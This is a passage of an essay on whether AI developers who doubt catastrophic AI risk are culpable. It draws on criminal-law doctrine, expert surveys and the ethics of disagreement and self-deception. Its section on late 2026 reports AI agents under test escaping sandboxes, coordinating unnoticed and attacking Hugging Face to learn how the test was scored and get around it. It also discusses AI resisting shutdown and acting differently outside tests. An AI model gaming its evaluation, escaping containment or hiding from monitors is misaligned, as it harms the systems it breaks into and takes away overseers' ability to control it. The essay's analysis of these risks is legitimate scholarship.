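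This assumes that B knew he might be wrong. Guerrero's principle covers only people who are aware of their own ignorance, and he concedes that those who are blamelessly unaware of it may have an excuse. B probably had some doubts, since he spent months arguing with able people who thought he was mistaken. Price suggests that anyone who dismisses the danger should ask whether she has realistically estimated the chance that she is wrong. If B made such an estimate and it was above zero, he had the awareness that Guerrero requires.

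## Whether blame requires awareness of the risk: recklessness and negligence

Suppose B released his system without any doubt and never asked how likely he was to be wrong. Guerrero's principle would not cover him. Whether he is still to blame depends on whether a person can be culpable for taking a risk he didn't notice, which criminal lawyers have argued about for decades. Subjectivists say he can't be, while objectivists say he can if he should have noticed the risk and was able to.

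### The Model Penal Code

Much of the debate uses the definitions in the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 for states to adopt or adapt. Under section 2.02, a person acts recklessly if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". He acts negligently if he "should be aware" of such a risk but isn't. In both cases, his conduct must be a "gross deviation" from what a law-abiding or reasonable person would have done in his situation.

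Whether the person saw the risk matters a great deal, because the code requires at least recklessness when a law doesn't specify the state of mind for a crime. A mistake is a defence if it means the defendant lacked the required state of mind, so even a foolish mistake is enough when the crime requires recklessness. A developer who is certain there is no danger can't consciously disregard it, however bad her reasons for being certain.

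### Alexander and Ferzan against Hart

Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan, the best-known subjectivists, rest their theory of criminal law on the claim that a person is culpable if he knowingly imposes risks on others in a way that shows too little concern for their interests (*Moral Ignorance*, 2018). This condition is less demanding than the regress argument's, since he has to know that his act is risky but needn't think it is wrong.

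Alexander and Ferzan think negligence is not culpable at all. Simons, in *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?*, discusses their example of Sam and Ruth, a couple who put their child in the bath, start the water and go downstairs to greet dinner guests who could help their careers. They know the child will be in danger if they don't return, but correctly believe they have plenty of time. They then become so absorbed in making a good impression that they forget the child, with tragic results. Alexander and Ferzan argue that once the couple had forgotten, they had no power to make themselves remember, so punishing them would be unjust.

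Simons expects most people to take this story as a strong counterexample to the theory. Parents usually remember a running bath by staying partly alert to it, not by deciding to remember it, and we can fairly expect them to stay alert even when the guests are important.

Alexander and Ferzan also argue that the "reasonable person" is an arbitrary standard. If he knows every relevant fact, anyone who causes harm by mistake falls short of him, and if he believes only what the defendant believed, nobody does. They see no principled way to choose a point between these extremes. Simons answers that the reasonable person has the defendant's actual beliefs, but the powers of perception, reasoning, investigation and self-control that the community fairly expects of someone in that position. To judge a developer, one would start from the papers she had read and the test results she had seen, and ask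 what a competent colleague would have concluded or gone on to check.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart defended the objectivist side in a 1961 essay. He thought fair punishment requires that the person had the normal capacity to take care and a fair opportunity to use it, but not that she was aware of the risk. He therefore asked whether she failed to take precautions a reasonable person would have taken, and whether she could have taken them, given her own abilities. *Punishing the Awkward, the Stupid, the Weak, and the Selfish* (2011) lists the standard explanations of how negligence can be blameworthy, and the first is that the person had the capacity to notice the risk but did not use it. Rudy's recent account of the surgeon who forgot to check a chart is related to Hart's view.

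Hart answers the worry about control with his second question. Simons describes a driver who looks away from the road to change a CD without thinking of the danger. The driver could have avoided the risk by paying a little more attention, and that seems to be enough control for blame.

### The haystack and the wheelie bin

Honest use of poor judgement has been no defence in civil law since the English case *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837). Menlove stacked hay near the edge of his land, close to two cottages that Vaughan owned. Badly stacked hay can heat up and catch fire by itself. People disagreed about whether this stack would, but they repeatedly warned Menlove over five weeks. Menlove had insured his own stock, and when advised to take the stack down, he said that "he would chance it". He did make a kind of chimney through the hay, which may have made matters worse. The stack caught fire,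 and the fire destroyed both cottages.

Menlove's lawyer argued that the jury should have considered only whether Menlove had acted honestly and to the best of his judgement. If he had, the lawyer said, he shouldn't have to pay for "the misfortune of not possessing the highest order of intelligence". Chief Justice Tindal replied that people's judgement is "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual", and held Menlove to the caution of a man of ordinary prudence.

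Menlove's remark suggests he knew of the risk, so a subjectivist could blame him too. The rule matters more for someone who honestly thinks the hay can't catch fire. Under the rule, a developer who tried her best but acted incompetently would still have to pay for the damage, although proving that she fell short is harder when experts disagree about the danger.

English criminal courts have changed their position on whether recklessness requires awareness of the risk. In *Caldwell* (1982), the House of Lords, then the highest court for English cases, decided that a person could be reckless without noticing the risk. *The unresolved problem of recklessness* criticises this test, which covered a person who "gives no thought to whether there is a risk" when the risk would be obvious to any reasonable person. Stark (2019), in *The Reasonableness in Recklessness*, discusses a lodger called Parker,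 who set fire to a sofa in the hope that the council would rehouse the woman he lodged with. He said he hadn't thought of the neighbours in the adjoining house, but this was no defence under *Caldwell*.

The House of Lords overruled *Caldwell* in *R v G* (2003). Two boys, aged 11 and 12, lit newspapers behind a shop, threw them under a wheelie bin and left, assuming the fire would go out. It spread to the shop and caused more than £1 million of damage. The Lords quashed their convictions. For criminal damage, prosecutors now have to show that the defendant was aware of a risk and that taking it was unreasonable in the circumstances he knew about. According to Stark, it can also be enough that he closed his mind to the risk.

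The case is a weak argument against Hart, because he would have asked whether boys of that age could have seen the danger, which was irrelevant under *Caldwell*. An adult who runs an AI company is also unlikely to persuade anyone that she could not have understood the danger.

The *Caldwell* test fit developer A, who gave the risk no thought, better than B, who thought about it for months and decided there wasn't one. Its wording didn't cover B, a gap lawyers called the *lacuna*. So even under *Caldwell*, a sincere disbeliever could argue that he wasn't reckless.

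### Punishment and compensation

A criminal conviction condemns a person and may send him to prison, so it matters whether he deserves it. If the court spares him, nobody else is punished in his place. An award of damages, however, decides who bears a loss. After the fire, either Menlove or Vaughan had to bear the cost of the cottages. Vaughan had done nothing wrong, so it seems fair to make Menlove pay for his carelessness, even if he was too foolish to know better.

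*The Innocence of Negligence* takes this contrast further than most lawyers would, arguing that failing to notice a risk is not blameworthy at all and that civil liability for negligence is therefore a kind of strict liability (liability without fault). *Negligence and Culpability*, a reply to Alexander and Ferzan, takes the middle position that a person can be blameworthy for a negligent act without deserving to suffer for it.

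According to Open Casebook, few major crimes can be committed through negligence, but homicide is an exception, and negligent homicide is a lesser crime than reckless homicide. The negligence usually has to be worse than the kind that makes someone liable for damages in a civil case. England has a similar crime, gross negligence manslaughter. Since a catastrophe would kill people, a developer might face such a charge even if she never saw the danger.

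### Developers A, B and C

A, who never considered the danger, is not reckless if it never even crossed her mind. But for Alexander and Ferzan, a vague sense of danger can be enough. Simons discusses their example of a driver who runs a red light with only a vague sense that it is dangerous. They treat her as aware of whatever danger she would name if asked. A may have felt a similar unease on the day of the release. She was reckless about deaths if she would have said "it might kill people", but not if she would have said "we might get sued". Simons objects that there may be no definite answer to what a vague feeling was about, yet on this theory the answer could determine whether someone is fined or imprisoned for life.

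On Hart's view, A is culpable if she was able to think of the danger and had a fair opportunity to do so. Any developer today has that opportunity.

If B had no doubts, he wasn't reckless. Unless he badly misread clear evidence, he wasn't grossly negligent either, because he did what a careful person would do to find out the truth. He could still lose a civil case. If a competent developer would have seen the flaw in his reasoning, the rule that Tindal applied to Menlove would make B pay damages, even if he was incapable of seeing it. Hart would not punish him for missing it if he was incapable of seeing it.

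C is more like Sam and Ruth. In the version of her story where she tells herself she will come back to the question, she expects to deal with the danger in time, but becomes absorbed in something that matters to her career and never does. By the time of the release she is certain there is no danger, so she isn't consciously disregarding one. Alexander and Ferzan also hold that a person is culpable only once she has let a risk out of her control, and when C dropped the question, she could still have stopped the release. On their theory, she doesn't seem to be culpable at either moment, unless she realised when she dropped the question that she might never return to it.

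This is a serious weakness in the theory. C had noticed the danger, so she was capable of noticing it, and she had months to act. Hart's two questions lead to the much more plausible verdict that she is culpable. An English court might also find that she had closed her mind to the risk, and the doctrine of wilful blindness covers some people who avoid confirming what they suspect.

### Whether a 1 per cent risk is substantial

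D put the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent, so he was aware of the risk. Under the *Model Penal Code*, he was reckless only if that risk was substantial and unjustifiable.

The code gives no figure for "substantial". The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, which explains a state law based on the code, says it is impossible to define precisely which risks a person may not ignore. Stark thinks the level can vary with the interest at stake. A 1 per cent chance of scratching someone's car is hardly substantial, but most people would call a man reckless if he pointed a revolver with 100 chambers and one bullet at a stranger and pulled the trigger. If D's catastrophe would kill everyone, D imposes that same 1 per cent risk of death on each person alive, so one could call the risk substantial without counting how many people he endangers.

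Suppose instead that the catastrophe would kill one person in a thousand. D's release would then carry a 1 per cent chance of 8 million deaths, even though each person's chance of dying would be only 1 in 100,000. The right figure is still 1 per cent, because the code's definition is about the risk that a death will result from the act, whoever dies.

Alexander and Ferzan would drop the word "substantial" and ask only whether the person had good enough reasons for the risk he believed he was taking. Simons agrees that the threshold should be dropped, or at least that it shouldn't apply to someone with especially bad reasons. The English test in *R v G* also refers only to "a risk". Without a threshold, even the version of B who put his risk at 0.1 per cent could be reckless for leaving out controls that cost almost nothing.

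D's best defence is that the risk was justified. The Hawaii commentary quotes a drafter of the model code, who says that "even substantial risks may be created without recklessness" if the person has a proper purpose. His example is a surgeon, who may perform a very dangerous operation if the patient has no safer chance of surviving. D could make a similar argument if his system would save enough lives, but he is acting without anyone's consent, whereas a surgeon normally has the patient's.

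Under the code, whether the risk was worth taking depends on how a law-abiding person would act, not on D's own opinion. Simons points out that Alexander and Ferzan also use a reasonable person to judge whether a risk is justified, though they reject that standard as a test of what people should notice. So under subjectivism, people who don't see a risk aren't to blame for taking it, but D and E don't escape blame merely because they think the risk is acceptable.

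### The worried builder and the denier

The subjectivist view leads to an awkward result. Suppose two companies build similar systems, and the evidence available to both supports a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe. The head of the first company accepts that figure, warns the public, and adds controls that halve the risk before releasing the system. The head of the second sincerely believes the risk is zero and adds no controls. The second has exposed everyone to twice as much danger as the first, but on this view the first may be reckless while the second is not culpable at all.

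A developer's public warnings about AI risk would also be evidence against him. If a catastrophe followed a release by Anthropic, prosecutors could use Amodei's essay to show that he knew about the danger, but they couldn't use LeCun's interviews that way if the system came from AMI Labs.

Subjectivists can answer that endangering people knowingly is especially bad. In another of Alexander and Ferzan's examples, Darla plays Russian roulette with Abe and kills him, though she is very fond of him. Her affection doesn't excuse her, and neither does a developer's sincere concern for humanity. A driver who knows his brakes are failing is also worse than one who doesn't if both drive at the same speed, but the worried developer has slowed down.

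As a partial remedy, Stark proposes that a person should normally count as reckless only if his belief in the risk was reasonable. He discusses a law professor who sees television reports of violence and takes his children to a conference in Tel Aviv anyway, believing that they will be in danger. The violence is all in Ramallah, and the children are never in danger. If belief alone is enough, the professor is guilty of recklessly endangering them, but Stark thinks his guilt should depend on whether his belief was reasonable. By the same reasoning, a developer who feared an AI catastrophe wouldn't be reckless if the fear were so baseless that no sensible, informed person would share it.

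If the worried builder's fear is merely exaggerated, Stark would judge him by the level of risk it was reasonable to believe in. A builder who puts the risk at 20 per cent when the evidence supports 2 per cent would have to justify taking a 2 per cent risk. Stark adds that someone who unreasonably underestimates a risk may be negligent. He would therefore consider the evidence in judging both men, whereas Alexander and Ferzan would judge each by what he believed.

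Negligence liability would stop the denier from escaping punishment altogether. It would also give companies less reason to avoid learning about the danger, because a court could ask what they should have known. But the denier would still face a lesser charge than the worried builder, and prosecutors would have to prove that his failure to see the danger was grossly negligent.

The worried builder's precautions should also count in his favour. Recklessness requires an unjustifiable risk, so he wouldn't be reckless if his controls had reduced the danger to a level that the benefits justified. If a 1 per cent risk was still too high, the controls would lessen his fault without removing it, just as a man who takes some of the bullets out of a revolver still may not fire it at people. His warnings also lessen his fault, since they gave governments and other companies a chance to act. But people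 who merely hear a warning haven't agreed to the risk, so warnings can't replace consent, which Simons thinks often justifies very small risks.

A legislature could avoid the problem by ignoring what developers believe. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), a paper about crimes that AI agents might commit, proposes strict liability offences for developers whose systems cause public harm or systemic risks. Under such a law, the worried builder and the denier would be equally guilty if their systems did the same harm. So would B, who had taken great care to find out whether his system was dangerous. Stark is inclined to think that strict liability has no place in criminal law, and B is a good example of why. Making his company pay for the damage would be reasonable, but sending him to prison would be much harder to justify.

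## Whether disagreement among experts makes disbelief reasonable

A jury deciding whether the denier was grossly negligent would have to ask whether a reasonable person in his position could have shared his belief. His lawyers would probably point to Yann LeCun, whose work helped make today's AI possible and who isn't worried about human extinction. They would argue that a developer can't be unreasonable for rejecting a risk that such a distinguished researcher also rejects.

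Citing a leading expert such as LeCun is a serious defence, because nobody can check every argument for herself and relying on such experts is normally sensible. A patient who takes the pills her cardiologist prescribes isn't careless, even if they harm her. But if several of the ten cardiologists she consulted had warned that the pills might kill her, she could hardly say she had no reason to worry. A developer who cites LeCun likewise has to address the experts who disagree with him.

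### Why some experts reject the risk

LeCun has long argued that large language models, the text-predicting systems behind products such as ChatGPT, won't reach human-level intelligence. He thinks learning to predict text doesn't teach a system how the physical world works or how to plan. De Agostini (2026), in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*, reports that LeCun expects *world models*, which learn about the physical world, to overtake language models. His company is developing world models.

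If LeCun is right about the limits of language models, a developer has some reason to think that her language model won't take over the world. She has much less reason to trust a system designed to overcome those limits, which is what LeCun is trying to build. He has argued that engineers could build safety constraints into such systems, but nobody can fully test that claim until the systems exist.

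Other sceptics doubt that AI will improve itself at a runaway pace. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) accepts that some systems can already propose and test changes to themselves, including ones that make them better at making further changes. But he points out that this alone doesn't demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence.

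LeCun also has an explanation for the July attack on Hugging Face. He told Forlini that OpenAI's agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes meant to isolate them were "leaky and horribly designed". He considers such incidents "totally preventable". If he is right, the attack showed that OpenAI was bad at cybersecurity, and the remedy is better engineering.

Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons, in *AI as Normal Technology*, have more to do with institutions. They expect AI to change the world over decades, because companies and laws adapt slowly. They also think a company would let a system make important decisions only after it had proved reliable at less important ones, so a system that pursued its goals in absurd or harmful ways would fail long before it had much power. They add that people can control a system without relying on it to have good goals, for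 example by limiting its permissions and monitoring what it does. Critics reply that a system might behave well only while it had little power, and that companies in a hurry may skip the early trials.

Philosophers have criticised the argument that AI would seek power. The argument starts from *instrumental convergence*, the idea that an agent can achieve almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and isn't switched off. An advanced system might therefore resist shutdown and gather resources whatever its goal was. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to examine what an agent would do if its desires were random. He finds that it would tend to preserve its desires, leave less to chance and keep its options open, but he finds no general tendency to acquire resources. He concludes that instrumental convergence supports the prediction of catastrophe only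 weakly.

These are good reasons to doubt that a catastrophe is nearly certain, but someone could accept them all and still put the chance at 1 per cent. Gallow's agent, for instance, keeps some of the tendencies that worry people.

### What surveys of experts have found

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It gathered the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and it analysed 1,580 responses after screening out people it had invited by mistake.

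AI Impacts asked survey respondents how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In total, 1,489 people answered the question, which had three versions. The median answer was 10 per cent, the mean was 18 per cent, and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues had surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, when the median was 5 per cent.

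The low response rate is a problem, because people who worry about AI may have been keener to reply than people who find the subject silly. But even if everyone who ignored the email thinks there is no risk, about 760 researchers with recent papers at leading venues put the chance at 10 per cent or more. So the worry isn't confined to a few eccentrics, though we can't tell from this what most researchers think.

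*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much the choice of respondents can matter. The audience at a Harvard event answered a slightly altered version of the 2023 question, and their median answer was already between 40 and 60 per cent before the event began.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but their date for the automation of every occupation was 2098. The two questions aren't identical, but a gap of 56 years suggests that many answers were rough guesses. Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. A researcher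 who worried more about deepfakes could still put the existential risk at 5 per cent.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that includes AI experts and *superforecasters*, who have excellent records of predicting other events. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that the institute asked them how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10 per cent of the world's population. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, gives the results from spring 2026.

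| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

The superforecasters provide the strongest support for disbelief, since they have a record of being right and are less worried than the experts. But their record comes mostly from questions about the next few years, so it is weaker evidence for their forecasts about 2100. Even their estimates are too high to treat as zero in practice. A catastrophe of this size would kill at least 800 million people, so a 2.4 per cent chance of it means at least 19 million expected deaths.

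*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures for a much broader kind of disaster. In late 2025, 272 experts answered questions about 24 risks from AI. They gave 18 of these risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations and governments carried on as they were. But a loss of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic even if nobody died, so these answers don't show that the experts expected mass death.

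### Whether disbelievers know the arguments

An expert's dissent is worth less if she has never examined the argument she rejects. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and received 111 responses. In his abstract, 78 per cent (77 in his table) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. Someone could consistently hold both views if, for instance, she put the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent and kept meeting people who put it at 50.

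Field also asked how well respondents knew concepts from AI safety research. Only 21 per cent knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and the least concerned respondents tended to be the least familiar with such concepts. Field suggests that some of the scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

His data don't establish this. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. The causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. About 9 per cent of his respondents were AI safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme. They know the vocabulary from their work, and many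 presumably chose that work because they were worried.

People can also understand an idea without knowing its name. Few respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence", but 51 per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

Field tested whether warnings change respondents' views by randomly assigning them to read one of four short passages, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, and asking for their views before and after. The answers hardly changed, and the data were too weak to show that the warnings had any effect. This gives little support to the claim that a proper inquiry would have left Developer C, who dropped her doubts during a funding round, just as confident. The passages took less than five minutes to read, while a proper inquiry would involve months of testing and argument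 with critics.

So it would be unfair to assume that a particular disbeliever is ignorant, or that reading more would change her mind. But if she can't explain why anyone thinks an AI system might resist being switched off, her dissent adds little to the case against the danger, however good she is at building AI.

### When peers disagree

Philosophers call two people *epistemic peers* on a question if they are about equally well informed and equally good at thinking about it. LeCun may not regard Amodei as a peer, since he calls him "deluded". It would be harder to deny that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared his Turing Award, are his peers. Forlini notes that LeCun is the only one of the three who isn't deeply concerned about the risks. A developer who relies on LeCun's eminence therefore has to explain why Hinton's and Bengio's doesn't count.

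David Christensen gives the example of two friends who each work out in their heads each person's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other gets $45, and in the past they have been right equally often. It would be odd for either to remain confident just because the answer is her own. *Conciliatory* views hold that people in this position should move towards each other's opinion, and Adam Elga's version gives both opinions equal weight.

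*Steadfast* views allow a person to keep her opinion, at least sometimes, when a peer disagrees. Thomas Kelly has argued that someone who has judged the evidence correctly needn't abandon her conclusion because a peer has misjudged it. This seems right if she has found a flaw in the peer's reasoning. But the person who made the mistake usually feels just as sure. The friends at the restaurant can check their answers with a calculator, but LeCun and Bengio have no comparable way to find out which of them has misjudged the evidence.

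Suppose Ana puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01 per cent and her peer Tom puts it at 10 per cent. If they conciliate by taking the ordinary average, they get about 5 per cent. Ana's estimate is so small that it hardly affects the result.

Another method averages the odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Ana's odds are 0.0001/0.9999, or about 0.0001, and Tom's are 0.1/0.9, or about 0.111. The geometric mean, which is the square root of their product, is

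$$\sqrt{0.0001 \times 0.111} \approx 0.0033$$

Odds of 0.0033 correspond to a probability of about 0.3 per cent. This method gives a tenfold difference in odds the same weight whether the odds are large or small, so Ana's figure has much more influence.

If the catastrophe would kill everyone alive, the ordinary average implies about 400 million expected deaths and the geometric average about 27 million. Both averages would also justify the year's delay in the earlier example, which was worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe was above 0.25 per cent.

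The methods differ more if Ana is steadfast. If she gives Tom's opinion only 1 per cent of the weight, an ordinary average still raises her figure from 0.01 to 0.11 per cent, while the geometric method hardly changes it. So a developer who is entitled to dismiss her critics almost completely may be able to keep roughly her original estimate. Even then, 0.01 per cent amounts to 800,000 expected deaths.

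Estimates of exactly 0% or 100% are a problem for the geometric method. If Ana's estimate were zero, the combined estimate would be zero however worried Tom was. An expert who was certain of catastrophe would likewise push the combined estimate to 100%. People who use this method therefore have to exclude or adjust such answers.

In practice, forecasters who disagree often don't move toward each other's views. *The Extinction Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters discussed global disasters during a forecasting tournament with prizes for accuracy, but the discussion didn't change minds on either side. Each group may have had good reasons to distrust the other's judgement, but stubbornness would have produced the same result.

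### Doubt, denial and independence

The patient who consulted ten cardiologists could reasonably say that she didn't know whether the pills were safe, but not that they were certainly safe because some of the cardiologists thought so. Similarly, disagreement among experts can make it reasonable for a developer to be agnostic about catastrophic AI risk. To be confident that there is no danger, she needs reasons to think the worried experts are wrong, and the fact that other experts disagree with them isn't such a reason.

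Agnosticism is not much of an excuse, because an agnostic knows that she may be exposing people to serious danger. Guerrero's principle therefore applies to her.

Many reported denials are also less definite than they sound. Field writes that LeCun believes the probability of catastrophe is effectively zero, but Field's reference list describes the 2023 post he cites as "P(doom) < 1%". A probability of 0.9 per cent would fit that description, and would mean 72 million expected deaths if the catastrophe killed everyone.

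It also matters whether the dissenters are independent. In *Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants 'no incidents' of AI cybersecurity*, Nolan (2026) reports Huang's view that AI agents can be contained and that the technology is "completely in our control". He may be right, but his company sells the chips that run it. A developer who wants support for her scepticism would do better to cite Narayanan and Kapoor, who are academics, though they don't say that the risk is zero.

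People who warn of catastrophe can have interests too. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews with 12 current and former employees of AI companies, several of whom spoke openly about extinction. One of them, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. The organisers admit that the sample is unrepresentative, with too many members of safety teams.

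Experts should also be independent of one another. If 20 employees have adopted their chief executive's opinion, they provide little more evidence than he does alone. The same goes for safety researchers who came to the subject through the same few books and fellowships. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth in AI than researchers at the leading companies. The company researchers may have known more about the newest systems, or their colleagues may have influenced them, and we can't tell which from this difference alone.

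### Disbelief in 2015, 2023 and late 2026

In 2015, AI could label photographs and play old video games, and the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Researchers in AI Impacts' first survey, a year later, thought machines were as likely as not to outperform people at every task by 2061. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had set out the case for danger in 2014, so developers could have read it. But they had no system that looked remotely capable of causing a catastrophe, so a developer who gave the risk some thought and dismissed it had a good excuse. Her excuse would have been weaker if she had dismissed the danger from all future AI, since nobody knew what that would be like.

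By 2023, language models could write working programs and pass professional exams. Researchers had moved their forecast for human-level AI to 2047, and their median estimate of the risk of catastrophe was 5 per cent. The heads of several leading AI companies had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. A developer could still respectably disbelieve in the risk, particularly if she shared LeCun's doubts about language models. She could also say that no AI agent had ever escaped from a test and attacked a real company.

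After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, she could no longer say that. As SMARTmania reports, an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and get around it. The researchers running the test didn't know at the time, according to Insider.gr. Other AI companies soon disclosed similar incidents.

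These incidents show that agents under test can reach real systems, that large numbers of them can work together in ways nobody intended, and that the people in charge can fail to notice. A developer who was confident because "we would see it happening" now has much less reason for confidence. The incidents don't show that AI will kill everyone. The agents were trying to do well in a test, and nobody has shown that they wanted power for its own sake. Killing billions of people would also require abilities far beyond those the agents demonstrated by breaking into a company's computers.

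LeCun's remark that the agents did what people had asked fits safety researchers' theory as well as his own. They have long warned that a system might pursue the goal it was given by means its designers never wanted. The two sides disagree about whether better sandboxes will keep working as the agents become more capable.

LeCun may be right that the attack was preventable, but OpenAI didn't prevent it. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, relays a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives about inadequate monitoring months before the attack. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. If that report is accurate, a developer can't rely on the danger being preventable unless she also has reason to think her company will act to prevent it.

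How much the incidents should change someone's mind depends on what she thought before and how well the incidents fit each side's view. Suppose she thinks such incidents were three times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, she should triple her odds of catastrophe. An estimate of 1 per cent becomes about 3 per cent, and one of 0.01 per cent becomes about 0.03 per cent. If bad sandboxes explain the incidents completely, the incidents were equally likely either way, and she shouldn't change her estimate.

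No evidence can raise a probability estimate of exactly zero, because evidence multiplies the prior odds and any multiple of zero is zero. This is a good reason never to assign zero probability to an outcome like AI catastrophe. A developer who is as confident in late 2026 as in 2015 that AI won't cause a catastrophe should be able to explain why nothing in between changed that confidence.

Some experts who were already worried have become more worried. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. There is little survey evidence from after the incidents. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in early October. About 64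 per cent thought it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 8 per cent thought it not at all plausible. The poll was small, and "plausible" doesn't specify a probability. Nearly half of the respondents also expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

### What would settle the dispute

Nobody can run an experiment to see whether AI causes human extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) instead proposes measuring how often people notice a specified dangerous behaviour in time, how often they then stop it, and how often essential services survive or recover from a disruption caused by AI.

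Suppose a company's staff notice 95 per cent of dangerous episodes in time and stop 99 per cent of those they notice. They would fail to stop about 6 per cent of all dangerous episodes. Most of those might do little harm, so 6 per cent is not the chance of a catastrophe. But a developer who says "we can always switch it off" is claiming that this share is practically zero, and she can test that claim.

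LeCun and his critics could also make competing predictions. If only bad engineering caused July's attack, well-designed sandboxes should hold even as the agents inside them become much more capable. If his critics are right, more capable agents should keep finding ways out that the designers didn't foresee. The two sides could agree on the tests in advance, with the critics designing the hardest ones.

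If the sandboxes held through several generations of increasingly capable systems, disbelief would be far easier to defend. That record still wouldn't justify putting the risk at zero, because a system might behave differently once it realised it was no longer in a test. If the agents kept escaping, a developer could no longer defend her confidence by pointing out that LeCun shared it.

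## Whether commercial interest undermines the excuse

Most people who decide whether an AI system is safe to release stand to gain from its release. A founder's shares may rise by hundreds of millions of dollars, and even a junior engineer may get a bonus. If such a person sincerely believes there is no danger and a catastrophe follows, survivors will suspect that she believed this because she stood to profit. Whether her financial interest weakens her excuse depends on how it affected her belief.

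### Four ways to be wrong and well paid

Suppose developer B, who studied the danger and took his objections to critics, also owns a tenth of his company. If he would have reached the same conclusion without the shares, his error is honest, though profitable, and his excuse is as good as before. People often have good reasons for profitable beliefs. For example, an oncologist who earns her living from chemotherapy isn't necessarily biased when she thinks it works.

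Motivated reasoning means letting what one wants to be true affect how one weighs evidence. Imagine a founder who reads ten studies of whether AI systems resist being switched off, five of them worrying and five reassuring. She spends an afternoon looking for faults in each worrying study and finds serious ones in four, but she accepts the reassuring studies without checking them. That leaves her with five reassuring studies and one worrying one. Every fault she found was real, so she sincerely thinks she has been careful. But she might have thrown out four of the reassuring studies too if she had examined them as closely.

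A person deceives herself when a wish or a fear keeps her from accepting a truth that her evidence already supports. If the founder had found no flaw in the worrying studies and still concluded that they showed nothing, she would be deceiving herself.

Wilful blindness means suspecting a fact and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it, as the founder would if she cancelled a test because she expected it to go badly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), the philosopher Richard Holton thinks that someone who readily admits to ignoring evidence because it would undermine a belief she cherishes is wilfully ignorant and not self-deceived. She is not mistaken about herself, whereas a self-deceiver would deny that she was ignoring anything.

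### Two accounts of self-deception

On the traditional account, deceiving oneself is like deceiving someone else. A liar believes one thing and gets her victim to believe the opposite, so a self-deceiver has to hold both beliefs. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception*, the philosopher Donald Davidson thought a person could do this as long as she kept the two beliefs apart. Ellen, a student in the Stanford Encyclopedia's article, seems to fit this account. She says she is doing well in biology, but she never looks at her test results and hurries off when her teacher wants to discuss them. Many people would say that she knows she is failing.

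Alfred Mele rejects this account. He thinks that, roughly, a person deceives herself if her belief is false, her evidence supports the opposite, and she came to the belief because her desires biased how she treated the evidence. For example, Allison might want her daughter not to have learning difficulties, and so misread the signs and conclude that her daughter has none. She can deceive herself this way without ever having believed, even unconsciously, that her daughter was struggling.

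The two accounts have very different implications for blame. If a self-deceived developer holds both beliefs, she believes at some level that her system is dangerous, so she can't plead factual ignorance. Zimmerman would still ask whether she was conscious of doing wrong, but philosophers such as Haji and Peels, who accept background awareness as enough, could easily blame her.

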